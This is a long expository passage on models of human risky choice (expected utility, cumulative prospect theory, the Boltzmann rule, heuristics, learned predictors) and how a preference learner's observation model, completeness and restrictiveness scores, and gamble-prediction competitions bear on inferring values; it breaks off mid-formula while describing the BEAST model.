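# Which models best predict human choices, and which should a preference learner assume?

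## Models of human choice and what a preference learner does with them

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices, such as bets in a laboratory, routes on a road, or judgments about which of two AI outputs is better. A preference learner, the system that makes this inference, never observes values directly, so it needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. This assumption, called its observation model, specifies the probability of each possible choice given the person's values.

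Psychologists and economists have built models of choice for decades, mostly to predict behaviour, and a preference learner could in principle use many of them. They fall roughly into five families: expected utility, prospect theory, the Boltzmann model, heuristics, and functions that a machine-learning system fits to data. We can show how they differ with a choice between 3 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 4 dollars with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing.

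### From choices back to values

Suppose the learner has several hypotheses about someone's values. The observation model gives the probability of the observed choice under each of them, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(values | choice) = P(choice | values) × P(values) / Z

Here P(values) is the learner's belief before seeing the choice, and Z is a constant that makes the updated probabilities add up to one. The learner assigns more probability to hypotheses that made the choice likely.

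A learner might consider two hypotheses about how a person values money. Under the first, every dollar is worth as much as the one before. Under the second, the value of a sum grows only as its square root, so each extra dollar is worth less. The person takes the sure 3. An observation model that assumes a lot of noise might give that choice a probability of 0.45 under the first hypothesis and 0.53 under the second, so a learner that started at even odds would become only 54% confident in the second. A model that assumes much less noise might give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.79, and the same choice would make the learner 87% confident.

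Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how widely this scheme applies in robotics. A person who compares two robot movements is choosing between them, and a person who switches the robot off is choosing that over letting it continue. The learner must also assume which options the person had, because people who demonstrate a task don't list what else they could have done. If it guesses the alternatives wrongly, it may infer the wrong values.

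Full Bayesian updating is often intractable, so many systems use maximum likelihood, which means searching for the values that make the observed choices most probable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write the procedure in a form equivalent to this:

θ̃ = the θ that maximises Σ log π̃(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the person's reward function, which scores how much the person wants each thing. The person did aₜ in situation sₜ, and π̃ is the model of human behaviour that the learner assumes. People actually follow some other rule, π\*, which the learner does not have.

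### Two ways to value a gamble

Expected utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. A gamble that pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ has the value

V = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where the utility function u converts money into what it is worth to the person. If u(x) = x, this is just the expected value, and the gamble beats the sure amount by 3.2 to 3. If u flattens as sums grow, the person is averse to risk: with a square-root utility the sure amount wins by 1.73 to 1.60. For utilities of the form xᵃ, the switch happens at an exponent of about 0.78.

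That gives a learner a definite target, u, but people also make choices that no u can explain. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a sure 3,000 and 4,000 with probability 0.80, and 80% took the sure amount. When they divided both probabilities by four, offering 3,000 with probability 0.25 or 4,000 with probability 0.20, 65% chose the 4,000 option. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig point out in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006) that, under expected utility, the first preference requires u(3,000)/u(4,000) to be above 4/5 and the second requires it to be below 4/5.

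Prospect theory was Kahneman and Tversky's response, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it the cumulative form (CPT) that most later comparisons use. It changes both ingredients of expected utility. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, through a value function:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The coefficient λ expresses loss aversion, the tendency of losses to weigh more than equal gains. Probabilities pass through a weighting function:

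w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With more than two outcomes, the weight of each outcome depends on its rank. The weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better). Losses work the same way, using the chances of doing at least that badly and strictly worse.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters separately for each of 25 graduate students. The median α was 0.88 for gains and losses alike, the median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these medians, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and an 80% chance as about 61%. The sure 3 is therefore worth 3^0.88, or 2.63, and the gamble 0.61 × 4^0.88, or 2.06.

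The probability weighting causes this result. With the same exponent and undistorted probabilities, the gamble would still have the higher value, 2.71 to 2.63. The weighting also produces the reversal that expected utility cannot. When both probabilities are cut to a quarter of their original values, the option with the larger prize has the higher value, 0.88 to 0.76.

### The Boltzmann rule is a rule for noise

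Both theories so far supply a value for each option and leave open how reliably people pick the better one. The Boltzmann model fills that gap by making the probability of an option rise exponentially with its value. For two options:

P(A) = exp(β V(A)) / [exp(β V(A)) + exp(β V(B))]

The parameter β, which roboticists call the rationality parameter, sets the amount of noise. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person almost always takes the option with the higher value, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on what the values can be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the same formula is also called multinomial logit, or Bradley–Terry when people compare pairs. Game theorists call it quantal response, and it competes there with level-k models of how far players reason about each other. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula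 by deriving it as the most random behaviour possible for a person whose choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best.

The formula does not specify how V is calculated. It could be the expected value, expected utility or CPT value of a gamble. Comparisons of "Boltzmann versus prospect theory" are therefore usually comparisons between two valuations. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), for instance, compares a robot that models its human partner as noisily rational with one that uses CPT. Its opening example is a choice between a certain 100 dollars and an 80% chance of 130 dollars. The gamble has the higher expected value, 104 dollars, but people tend to refuse it. In a case like this, the two robots differ in how they model the person's valuation of the gamble, and either valuation could be combined with exponential noise.

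With β set to 1, the problem of the 3 and the 4 comes out like this:

| Valuation | Sure 3 | Gamble on 4 | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3.00 | 3.20 | 0.55 |
| Expected utility, square-root u | 1.73 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| CPT, 1992 parameters | 2.63 | 2.06 | 0.36 |

Changing β moves these probabilities towards or away from one half, but never across it. If most people take the sure amount, a Boltzmann model based on expected value therefore gets the majority choice wrong at every positive β. A β of 1 is not a natural default either, because β depends on the units of value. If the amounts were 3,000 and 4,000 instead of 3 and 4, the expected values would differ by 200, and at β = 1 the model would predict the gamble with near certainty. β must therefore be estimated from data or guessed.

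*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in theory and in experiments, that overestimating β does particular harm to the inferred reward. In the earlier example, raising β from 1 to 10 increased confidence from 54% to 87%. The paper also found that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β approximates many systematic biases well enough to improve the inference. This is compatible with the earlier point about one half, because a lower β cannot correct a mistaken ranking of the options but does stop the learner from reading too much into choices it has misunderstood.

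### Rules of thumb and learned functions

Some psychologists doubt that people compute anything like V, and think they instead use heuristics, which are simple rules that use only part of the information. For example, someone using minimax picks the option whose worst outcome is better, so they take the sure 3 over a gamble that might pay nothing.

Brandstätter and colleagues proposed a more elaborate rule, the priority heuristic. For gambles with gains only, a person first compares the minimum gains. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer (rounded to a convenient number), the person takes the option with the higher minimum. Otherwise the person compares the probabilities of the minimum gains, and decides on that basis if they differ by at least ten percentage points. If they don't, the person takes the option with the higher maximum gain. In the running problem,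 a tenth of the maximum is 0.4, which rounds to 0.5. The minimum gains are 3 and 0, so the person takes the sure amount without considering the 0.8 probability.

A preference learner would find this rule awkward to use. Taken literally, it gives the gamble a probability of zero, and a single person who gambles refutes it, so it needs at least an error rate before it can serve as an observation model. The larger difficulty is that it has no free parameters. If everybody follows the same rule with the same thresholds, then a choice between gambles carries no information about how one person's attitude to risk differs from another's. The heuristic can even yield cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and so on down to E, and then E to A. Brandstätter and colleagues count this in its favour, because people do sometimes choose in that way. No assignment of fixed values to the five gambles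 would reproduce the cycle. (Some models sit between the camps, among them BEAST, which adds a few mentally simulated outcomes to an option's expected value.)

The fifth family drops the psychology, or most of it. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, define a theory of risky choice as any function from a pair of gambles to the probability that people choose the first. A neural network can learn such a function from examples:

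P(A) = g(payoffs of A, probabilities of A, payoffs of B, probabilities of B)

Constraining the network recovers older theories. If the network can learn only the utility curve u, and must combine utilities and probabilities in the usual way under an exponential choice rule, the result is expected utility with a utility function that doesn't have to be specified by hand. A looser version gives each gamble its own value without fixing how payoffs and probabilities combine. The unconstrained version lets everything about one gamble affect how people see the other. It makes no useful prediction about the problem of the 3 and the 4 until it is trained, and its prediction then depends on the training data.

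The unconstrained network gives the probability of a choice given the *problem*. To infer a person's values from their choices, a preference learner needs an observation model, which gives the probability of a choice given those *values*. The network with a learned u has a term that the learner could read as a value, but the unconstrained network does not, so somebody would have to add one and decide what it means.

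### Whose choices, and what they knew

A prediction of 0.36 for the gamble can mean that each person would take it 36 times out of 100, or that 36 people in 100 always take it and the other 64 never do. A model of the population's choice rate scores equally well in both cases, but a preference learner that serves one person has to distinguish between them.

The large gamble datasets mostly record how often people chose each option. *A very quick primer on risky choice and prospect theory*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces an entry from Peterson and colleagues' dataset. Fifteen people chose between a gamble that paid 26 with probability 0.95 and otherwise lost 1, and another that paid 21 with probability 0.95 and otherwise 23. They picked the second in 62.67% of choices, although its expected value is lower (21.1 against 24.65). This rate is consistent with five choices per person. If everyone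 had the same probability of picking the second gamble and made each choice independently, the standard deviation of their individual rates would be only about 0.22, but the entry reports 0.38. The average therefore probably hides strong individual preferences for one gamble or the other.

The ranking of models can change with what is being predicted. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, recount that the priority heuristic beat CPT at predicting the majority choice across 260 problems, and that CPT then beat the heuristic at predicting individual choices. Three of the paper's four authors had proposed the heuristic, which makes their report of its defeat more believable. In other cases the ranking stays the same but the margin is small. Peterson and colleagues tuned their best readable model, a mixture of classic utility and weighting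 functions, to each participant. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and choice) on new decisions was 0.058, against 0.063 for prospect theory.

Individuals are hard to predict partly because they are not very consistent. When Tversky and Kahneman put the same gambles to the same students on different days, the amounts they would accept in place of a gamble correlated at only 0.55 on average.

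A learner also has to know how the person found out about the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave students at the Technion in Haifa the choice between 3 for sure and 4 with probability 0.8. Of the 25 who read a description, 36% took the gamble. The match with the CPT figure in the table is a coincidence, since β = 1 was arbitrary. Another 25 saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs before choosing, and 88% of them took the gamble. With the CPT parameters above, no β gives 88%, but expected value does with a β of about 10.

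This is partly because people sample very little. Across the six problems in the experiment, the median was 15 draws, or about seven per option, and 78% of participants saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implies. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that Craig Fox and Liat Hadar later attributed the discrepancy to this sampling error, but argue that sampling error does not fully explain it.

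Sampling error alone would mislead a learner. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 21% chance of never seeing it pay nothing. As far as that person knows, the choice is between a sure 3 and a sure 4, so taking the 4 shows no appetite for risk, but a learner that uses the true probability of 0.8 will infer one. Like this one, most choices outside the laboratory come without stated odds.

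### Prediction and inference

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a model of systematically suboptimal behaviour, argues that a learner should use the model that predicts choices best, because a model that predicts better should lead to better reward learning. If a model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, a learner that inverts the model will not recover the right reward when the reward is unknown. The paper leaves testing this to future work.

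The model that best predicts choices may not be the best observation model for a preference learner. For example, a person who takes a sure 3 over a 0.8 chance of 4 may have a utility for money that flattens quickly, or may value money almost in proportion to its amount and underweight the 0.8. Both accounts predict the choice, but they attribute different values to the person.

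## Scoring a choice model against the best achievable prediction

A choice model's raw prediction error is hard to interpret. People give different answers to the same problem, so even a perfect theory would make errors. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 55% accuracy, which would be a striking success for predicting stock prices but a very poor result for predicting the movement of planets.

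A useful score shows where a model's error falls between that of a naive rule and that of the best possible prediction from the same information. To compute it, an analyst splits the data, chooses a measure of error (a loss), sets the naive baseline, estimates the lowest achievable error, and calculates how much of the gap between the baseline's error and that minimum the model closes. The score depends on all of these choices, sometimes heavily.

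### What to hold out

A flexible model can memorise the data it is fitted to, so the analyst fits it on one part of the data and scores it on the rest. In tenfold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into ten parts, scores the model on each part after fitting it on the other nine, and averages the ten errors. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that testing on held-out data is essential for neural networks but not strictly necessary for a theory with only a few parameters.

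The held-out data can contain new answers, new problems or new people. Fudenberg and colleagues assign individual answers to the ten parts at random, so the same gamble appears in both the training and the test data. This tests how well a model predicts further answers to familiar problems. Splitting by problem tests whether it can predict answers to new ones. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) splits by person instead. A preference learner often has a different task from all of these, which is to use some of a person's choices to predict what the same person will do in a new situation.

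### Measures of error

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between prediction and data. Suppose that a fraction p of the population would take a gamble, that a model predicts q, and that N people who each choose once take it at the rate r. Averaged over possible samples,

E(q − r)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/N

The last term is a noise floor that comes from sampling alone. With 16 people and a true rate of 0.5, it is 0.25/16, or about 0.0156, and even a model that predicts exactly 0.5 will have that error on average. Subtracting the floor from scores of 0.020 and 0.018 leaves 0.0044 and 0.0024, so one model's error is nearly twice the other's even though their raw scores are close.

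The floor is higher when the same people choose repeatedly. In the entry from Peterson and colleagues' dataset described earlier, 75 independent choices would give a floor of about 0.003. But the choices came from 15 people whose individual rates had a standard deviation of 0.38, so the floor is 0.38²/15, or about 0.010. An analyst who treated the choices as independent would mistake the difference for model error.

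The equivalent number of observations (ENO), which Ido Erev and colleagues defined in 2007, converts a model's error into a number of people. Imagine predicting the next person's choice from the average of n earlier people. The expected squared gap between that average and the true rate is p(1 − p)/n, while the model's is (q − p)². The two predict equally well when n = p(1 − p)/(q − p)². Over many problems this becomes

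ENO = S² / (M − S²)

where M is the model's average squared error on individual choices and S² is the average variance among people who face the same problem. If a model has an ENO of 20, an analyst would have to observe 20 people before their average predicted the next person as well as the model does.

Two other measures are common. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made. Log loss is the average log-likelihood per choice with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The percentage of majority choices predicted is how often the model predicts the option that most people chose.

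These measures can disagree completely. Here are three invented models and two problems, in which 5% and 55% of a very large population take the gamble:

| | Predicted rates | MSE | ENO | Log loss | Majorities right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.001 and 0.48 | 0.004 | 40 | 0.522 | 1 of 2 |
| Model Y | 0.15 and 0.48 | 0.007 | 20 | 0.474 | 1 of 2 |
| Model Z | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.040 | 4 | 0.562 | 2 of 2 |

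X has the lowest MSE, but Y has the lowest log loss because X assigns a probability of only 0.001 to a choice that one person in twenty makes. Z has by far the worst MSE but is the only model that predicts both majority choices correctly, since the others predict 48% for an option that 55% of people choose. ENO ranks models in the same order as MSE when they are tested on the same data, but it can reverse comparisons across datasets. For example, a squared gap of 0.01 from the true rate gives an ENO of 25 when people split evenly, but about 5 when 95% of them choose the same option.

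Log loss is the most relevant of these measures for a preference learner that uses Bayes' rule or maximum likelihood, because such a learner multiplies the same probabilities that log loss is computed from. If the learner assumed model X, it would treat a fairly ordinary choice as a one-in-a-thousand event, so it might drop a correct hypothesis about someone's values.

### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues define the completeness of a model as

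(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

where each E is an expected error on new data. A model that does no better than the naive rule scores 0, and one that predicts as well as the available information allows scores 1.

Their data on risk come from 179 students in Zurich, who stated certainty equivalents for 50 two-outcome gambles. A certainty equivalent is the smallest sure payment that a person would prefer to the gamble. The naive rule predicts that this payment equals the gamble's expected value.

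For games, the paper uses 23,137 choices that people made the first time they encountered one of 486 games with three actions per player. The naive rule guesses at random, and the error is the share of wrong predictions. The model is the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, which is related to level-k but has each player respond to a mixture of all the levels below. In a third task, online workers made up sequences of eight coin flips meant to look random, and the goal was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven.

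| Task and model | Naive error | Model's error | Best achievable | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalents, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Certainty equivalents, CPT | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games without dominated actions, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where level-k play misses the largest joint payoff, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
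| Games with a clear level-1 action, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Invented coin flips, best model | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

No rule based on the gamble alone could get an MSE below about 65.58, so an MSE of 67.38 is close to the best achievable. In the games, the cognitive hierarchy model makes fewer mistakes in the second set than in the first, but so would the best possible predictor, and the model's completeness is almost the same in both sets.

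For the coin flips, the paper's introduction gives the best model a completeness of 24%, but the prediction errors reported in its results imply 14%. Both figures are well below the 59% achieved by a rule that uses only the number of heads in the first seven flips.

The 11% for expected utility needs a caveat, because the paper uses the gamble's expected utility itself as the predicted sure payment, without converting it back into money. With a square-root utility, a gamble that is nearly certain to pay 100 would get a prediction of about 10. This keeps the fitted exponent close to 1 (it is 0.98), where expected utility is almost the same as the naive rule. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) makes the conversion and still finds a large gap between the theories, with expected utility at 25% and CPT at 98% on the 25 gambles over gains.

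The choice of baseline matters just as much. Einsiedler analyses the same 25 gambles but uses the midpoint between the two prizes as the baseline, because expected value is already a theory of choice. Expected utility then scores 62%, whereas the same errors would give it about 24% if expected value were the baseline.

Completeness also depends on what information about the person the model uses. An error of 65.58 corresponds to a typical gap of about 8 francs between one student's answer and the average answer to the same gamble, and CPT with one set of parameters for everybody can't reduce that error. Fudenberg and colleagues also sorted new people into three groups by their answers to five gambles and predicted their answers to the other 45. The best achievable error fell to 55.45 and CPT's to 57.14, for a completeness of 96%. CPT was nearly complete both times, even though its predictions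 of individuals improved considerably, so high completeness for the average person doesn't show that a model captures how people differ.

### Estimating the best achievable error

All the ceilings in the table come from lookup tables. A lookup table has one row for each distinct problem and predicts that row's average training answer or, for games, its most common action. With enough answers per row, no other rule that uses the same description of the problem can beat the lookup table. The gambles have almost 180 answers each, and the 128 possible openings of a coin sequence have about 170 each.

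With too few answers, the lookup table predicts badly, the ceiling comes out too low, and the theory looks better than it is. Fudenberg and colleagues recomputed their tables on random fractions of the data, which shows how large this effect is. With 30% of the coin sequences, the table's error rises from 0.2441 to 0.2479. If the best theory's error stayed the same, its completeness would rise from 14% to 38%. With 20% of the sequences, the table does worse than guessing. With 10% of the certainty equivalents, the table's error is 69.47, so CPT would appear to be 106% complete. At the full sample sizes, the table's errors have mostly levelled off, which is the main reason to trust the published figures.

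A lookup table also can't predict choices in problems missing from its training data, so it is useless when the analyst splits the data by problem, and of little use outside the laboratory, where the same situation rarely occurs twice. The usual substitute is a flexible machine-learning model, such as Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network for choices between gambles. Apart from sampling error, such a model can only underestimate the best achievable accuracy. In the games without dominated actions, for instance, an ensemble of decision trees had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for the lookup table. Using the trees as the ceiling would raise the cognitive hierarchy's completeness from 68% to about 81%.

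Liang lists several other settings in which economic models are nearly complete when algorithms stand in for the best achievable prediction, including three-outcome gambles and average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Liang cautions that the algorithms might outperform the models with more data.

### Restrictiveness

A lookup table is 100% complete by construction and embodies no theory at all. A high score is therefore only informative if the model could have failed. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this by fitting models to made-up data. The restrictiveness of a model is the average, over many made-up datasets, of

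(error of the best-fitting version of the model) / (error of the naive rule)

A value of 0 means that the model can fit anything, and 1 means that it never improves on the naive rule.

For the 25 gambles over gains, the paper drew 100 random sets of certainty equivalents, requiring only that each lie between the gamble's two prizes and that a better gamble never get a lower value. CPT's restrictiveness was 0.29, meaning that it was 71% complete on this random data. That makes its 95% completeness on the real students less impressive. Restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 when the random data came from slightly different distributions, and it was 0.50 on a set of three-outcome gambles.

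The results for models of play in games are very different. The cognitive hierarchy has a restrictiveness of 0.915, so its partial success reflects a real regularity in how people play. The paper also tested a simpler model, in which each player expects the opponent to act at random and picks an action by the Boltzmann rule. This model is 73% complete at predicting how often people choose each action, measured by log-likelihood, while the cognitive hierarchy is only 44% complete. The simpler model is also slightly more restrictive, at 0.930.

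Counting correct guesses would have missed this. In the 2019 analysis, the cognitive hierarchy's best guess was always the level-1 action, which is also the simpler model's best guess. Only a measure that uses the predicted probabilities can separate the two models.

### Language models on the same scale

The 2026 paper by Fudenberg, Gao and You extends restrictiveness to procedures that can't be written as a formula, such as a language model that reads a dataset and writes a program to predict new cases. The test gives the procedure a sample of gambles with certainty equivalents generated by a made-up rule, and checks how well it predicts the certainty equivalents that the same rule gives for 1,000 other gambles. The table shows the results with 100 gambles per sample. Completeness is measured on the Zurich data, with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to predict from small tables, as the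 ceiling.

| Procedure | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.249 | 0.852 |
| CPT, three parameters | 0.976 | 0.123 |
| CPT, two parameters | 0.976 | 0.584 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, one attempt without running code | 0.988 | 0.328 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an agent that can run code | 0.989 | 0.025 |
| TabPFN | 1 (ceiling) | 0.014 |

On human data, nearly every model here except expected utility performs equally well. Two-parameter CPT comes within about one percentage point of the agent, even though the agent could have fitted almost any sensible pattern and CPT could not. This is much stronger evidence for CPT's structure than its completeness alone. Earlier exposure to the Zurich data, which are public, may also have raised the language models' scores.

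High restrictiveness is harder to interpret for a procedure than for a formula, because it can result from poor work. In the single-attempt condition, 28 of the 100 programs used fixed coefficients and estimated nothing from the sample. Their restrictiveness was 0.659, compared with 0.206 for the programs that did estimate. On the real data, both versions of Claude chose a utility function combined with probability weighting every time, so the more flexible procedure produced much the same kind of theory.

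The two-parameter CPT in the table keeps utility curvature and the shape of the weighting function, but drops the parameter that raises or lowers the whole weighting curve. The preferred version in the 2020 paper kept both weighting parameters and made utility linear. Its completeness was 0.91, against 0.84 for the version with curvature. But that paper also left utilities unconverted, which puts any version that relies on curvature at a disadvantage. The choice matters for a preference learner because, with linear utility, all risk aversion has to come from distorted probabilities.

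The 2026 paper also includes a test of inference. It simulated shoppers choosing among 24 products, fitted standard models to the market shares, and checked both the predicted shares and the implied price elasticities, which measure how strongly a product's share responds to a price. An economist would want to know the elasticities but can't observe them directly in such data, and has to derive them from the fitted model, much as a preference learner derives values. Moving from a plain Boltzmann model to one in which shoppers differ in their tastes cut the error on shares from 18% to 14% of the baseline, but raised the error on cross-price elasticities, the effects of one product's price on another's share, from 27% to 42%. Better prediction doesn't always make the elasticities less accurate, as TabPFN and the agent did better than both models on shares and elasticities alike.

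### Parameters fixed in advance

Completeness and restrictiveness both evaluate a model at its best-fitting parameters. Einsiedler asks how well a theory predicts before it is fitted to the data at hand. Einsiedler's measure, probabilistic completeness, replaces the fitted model's error with the average error over parameter values drawn from a distribution chosen beforehand.

When parameters are drawn from a distribution based on earlier published estimates, CPT's completeness falls from 0.972 to 0.641. Expected utility falls less, from 0.616 to 0.521, while disappointment aversion, a theory in which people underweight the better outcome, drops from 0.626 to 0.020. If the parameters are drawn evenly from the permitted range, CPT scores −0.495, worse than always predicting the midpoint.

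If we instead average the predictions of all the draws and then score the average, the same uninformed CPT is 0.811 complete. A Bayesian learner predicts with this kind of average, so probabilistic completeness understates how well it would do with a wide range of hypotheses.

Einsiedler also treats the distribution as a description of how people differ, and scores how well it reproduces the whole spread of answers to each gamble. The best-fitting mixture of expected-utility maximisers scores 0.189, against 0.890 for a mixture of people who follow CPT. These scores assume that people answer without random error, so differences in parameters must explain all the variation. Expected utility would score better if some noise were allowed.

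### Fit and flexibility in one number

Completeness and restrictiveness leave the analyst with two numbers and no rule for trading one against the other. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines them by treating a model as a code for the data. A good model gives a short description:

length = −log P(data | best-fitting parameters) + COMP

COMP = log Σ P(dataset | parameters that fit that dataset best)

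The sum runs over every dataset that the experiment could have produced, so a model that can fit many of them gets a large penalty. For a single choice between two options, a model with a free choice probability can fit either outcome perfectly, so its first term is zero, but the sum is 1 + 1 and its penalty is log 2. A model that fixes the probability at one half has a first term of log 2 and a penalty of zero. Both descriptions have length log 2, so the flexible model's perfect fit gives it no advantage.

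Cueva tested the compression measure on data simulated from expected utility and from dual theory, which has linear utility and weighted probabilities. Each theory has two parameters. When expected utility had generated the data, the compression measure identified it 99% of the time, compared with 68% for cross-validation and 48% for AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise a model for its number of parameters. The compression measure gives dual theory a larger penalty than expected utility, 5.12 against 1.88, because dual theory's two parameters change separate features of the weighting curve and can reproduce a wide range of behaviour. When dual theory had generated the data, every method identified it at least 99% of the time.

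In about a third of the expected-utility datasets, the model with the better held-out predictions was the wrong one. A preference learner that chose its model by cross-validation on those datasets would have inferred that people with curved utility valued every dollar equally. Cueva's reanalysis of the Zurich experiment favours simple probability-weighting models over richer versions of prospect theory.

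## Competitions to predict choices between gambles

A researcher who scores models on held-out data still decides which gambles people face and which models to compare, and can keep adjusting both until a favoured model wins. In a prediction competition, the people who build the models don't make those decisions. The organisers write a procedure that generates choice problems at random, run an experiment on one set of problems, and publish the problems with the choices people made. Entrants then submit a model as a finished computer program. The organisers rank the programs by how well they predict new participants' choices on a second set of problems generated by the same procedure.

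The problems are random, so nobody can select ones that suit a theory. Entrants must also fix every parameter before they see the results, so they can't fit their models afterwards. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2010), in *A Choice Prediction Competition*, also favor competitions because researchers are more likely to finish a paper when their own model does well, which tends to make readers distrust published comparisons.

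### Described and experienced odds

Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth organised the first three competitions in 2008. Each problem offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes. On average, the sure amount equalled the gamble's expected value. In about two thirds of the problems, one outcome of the gamble had a probability below 10%.

In the "description" competition, participants read the odds. In the "sampling" competition, they drew cards from two unlabelled decks for as long as they liked and then chose once, much as in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues described earlier. In the "repeated" competition, they chose between two buttons 100 times and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. Each competition used 60 problems to fit the models and 60 to test them, with 20 people per problem. The organisers also posted their own models, which did not count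 in the ranking.

| Competition | Winning entry | ENO | Organisers' best model | ENO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Logistic regression on the payoffs and probabilities | 37 | CPT with noise | 81 |
| Sampling | Average of four decision rules | 26 | Comparison of two small samples | 15 |
| Repeated | Recall of similar past trials | 32 | Small samples from memory, always including the latest outcome | 47 |

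(For the winner in description, Erev and colleagues print an ENO of 56, but the error they report for it implies about 37.)

The models that did well when people were told the odds weight payoffs by probabilities. Those that did well when people learned from experience mostly base each choice on a few remembered outcomes, which tend not to include rare events. The winner of the sampling competition included a version of CPT, but with parameters that underweight rare events instead of overweighting them.

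A model that predicts well in one setting can do very badly in another. The version of CPT that reached an ENO of 81 on described gambles scored only 2.3 and 2.2 on the two kinds of experience. Predicting that half of the people will gamble on every problem scores higher, at 5.4 and 6.8. The winner of the sampling competition also did worse than this constant guess on described gambles, scoring 1.1 against 1.9. A preference learner that is wrong about how someone learned the odds could therefore do worse than one that treats every choice as a coin flip.

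People's intuitive predictions were not much better. The organisers paid 32 Harvard students to predict the choice rates for described gambles, after the students had played the gambles themselves. Their median ENO was 1.9, and their average guess was too close to one half in 97% of the problems.

### Fourteen anomalies in one experiment

Many decisions fall between these settings, because people often read a description first and then see what happens. Erev, Ert and Ori Plonsky designed their 2015 competition, CPC15, to find one model that would cover the whole range. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues collected 14 known departures from maximising expected value. These include the patterns that prospect theory was designed to explain, people's dislike of bets with unknown odds, and the underweighting of rare events after experience.

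The data for fitting came from 30 problems chosen to reproduce the anomalies and 60 random ones, and the test used another 60 random problems. Israeli students faced each problem 25 times for real money. They got no feedback on the first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid.

All 14 anomalies appeared, but most were weaker than in the original studies. In the choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, 42% of choices without feedback went to the gamble, compared with 20% in Kahneman and Tversky's version, which had prizes in the thousands. When the organisers divided both probabilities by four, 61% of choices went to the option with the larger prize, so the reversal that expected utility can't explain remained. Once people had feedback, the two rates were 60% and 62%, and the reversal almost disappeared.

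Feedback generally moved people towards whichever option paid more on most trials, which was often but not always the one with the higher expected value. In one problem, people could take a sure 29 or a gamble that was worth 27.6 on average but paid more than 29 four times out of five. Feedback moved them towards the gamble. A preference learner that did not account for this effect would wrongly infer that people had become more willing to take risks.

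### How BEAST makes a choice

The organisers' own model for CPC15 was BEAST. It predicts that a person chooses option A over option B if

(EV_A − EV_B) + (S_A − S_B) + e > 0

EV is the best estimate of each option's expected value, and it is exact when the person knows the odds. When the person doesn't know an option's odds, the estimate starts somewhat pessimistic and moves towards the payoffs they observe.

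S is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines. Each simulated person imagines one, two or three outcomes per option, and produces each of them with one of four "sampling tools":

- The unbiased tool draws from the stated odds. It applies the same "luck level" to both options, so a draw at the 70th percentile of one gamble goes with a draw at the 70th percentile of the other. After feedback begins, it picks a past trial at random and recalls what both options paid.
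- The uniform tool treats all possible outcomes as equally likely.
- The sign tool draws from the same source as the unbiased tool but keeps only whether an outcome is a gain, a loss or zero. It replaces every gain with the full range of payoffs in the problem, and every loss with minus that range.
- The pessimistic tool takes the worst outcome of each option. It does this only if a gain is possible and the two worst outcomes are clearly different, and otherwise it works like the uniform tool.

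The last term, e, is normally distributed noise. Its standard deviation ranges from 0 to 7 shekels across simulated people in the fitted model. BEAST sets the noise to zero when one option is plainly better, as in a choice between a sure 3 and a sure 2.

Feedback changes how often people use each tool. After t trials with feedback, the probability that a draw uses one of the three biased tools is

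β / (β + 1 + t^θ)

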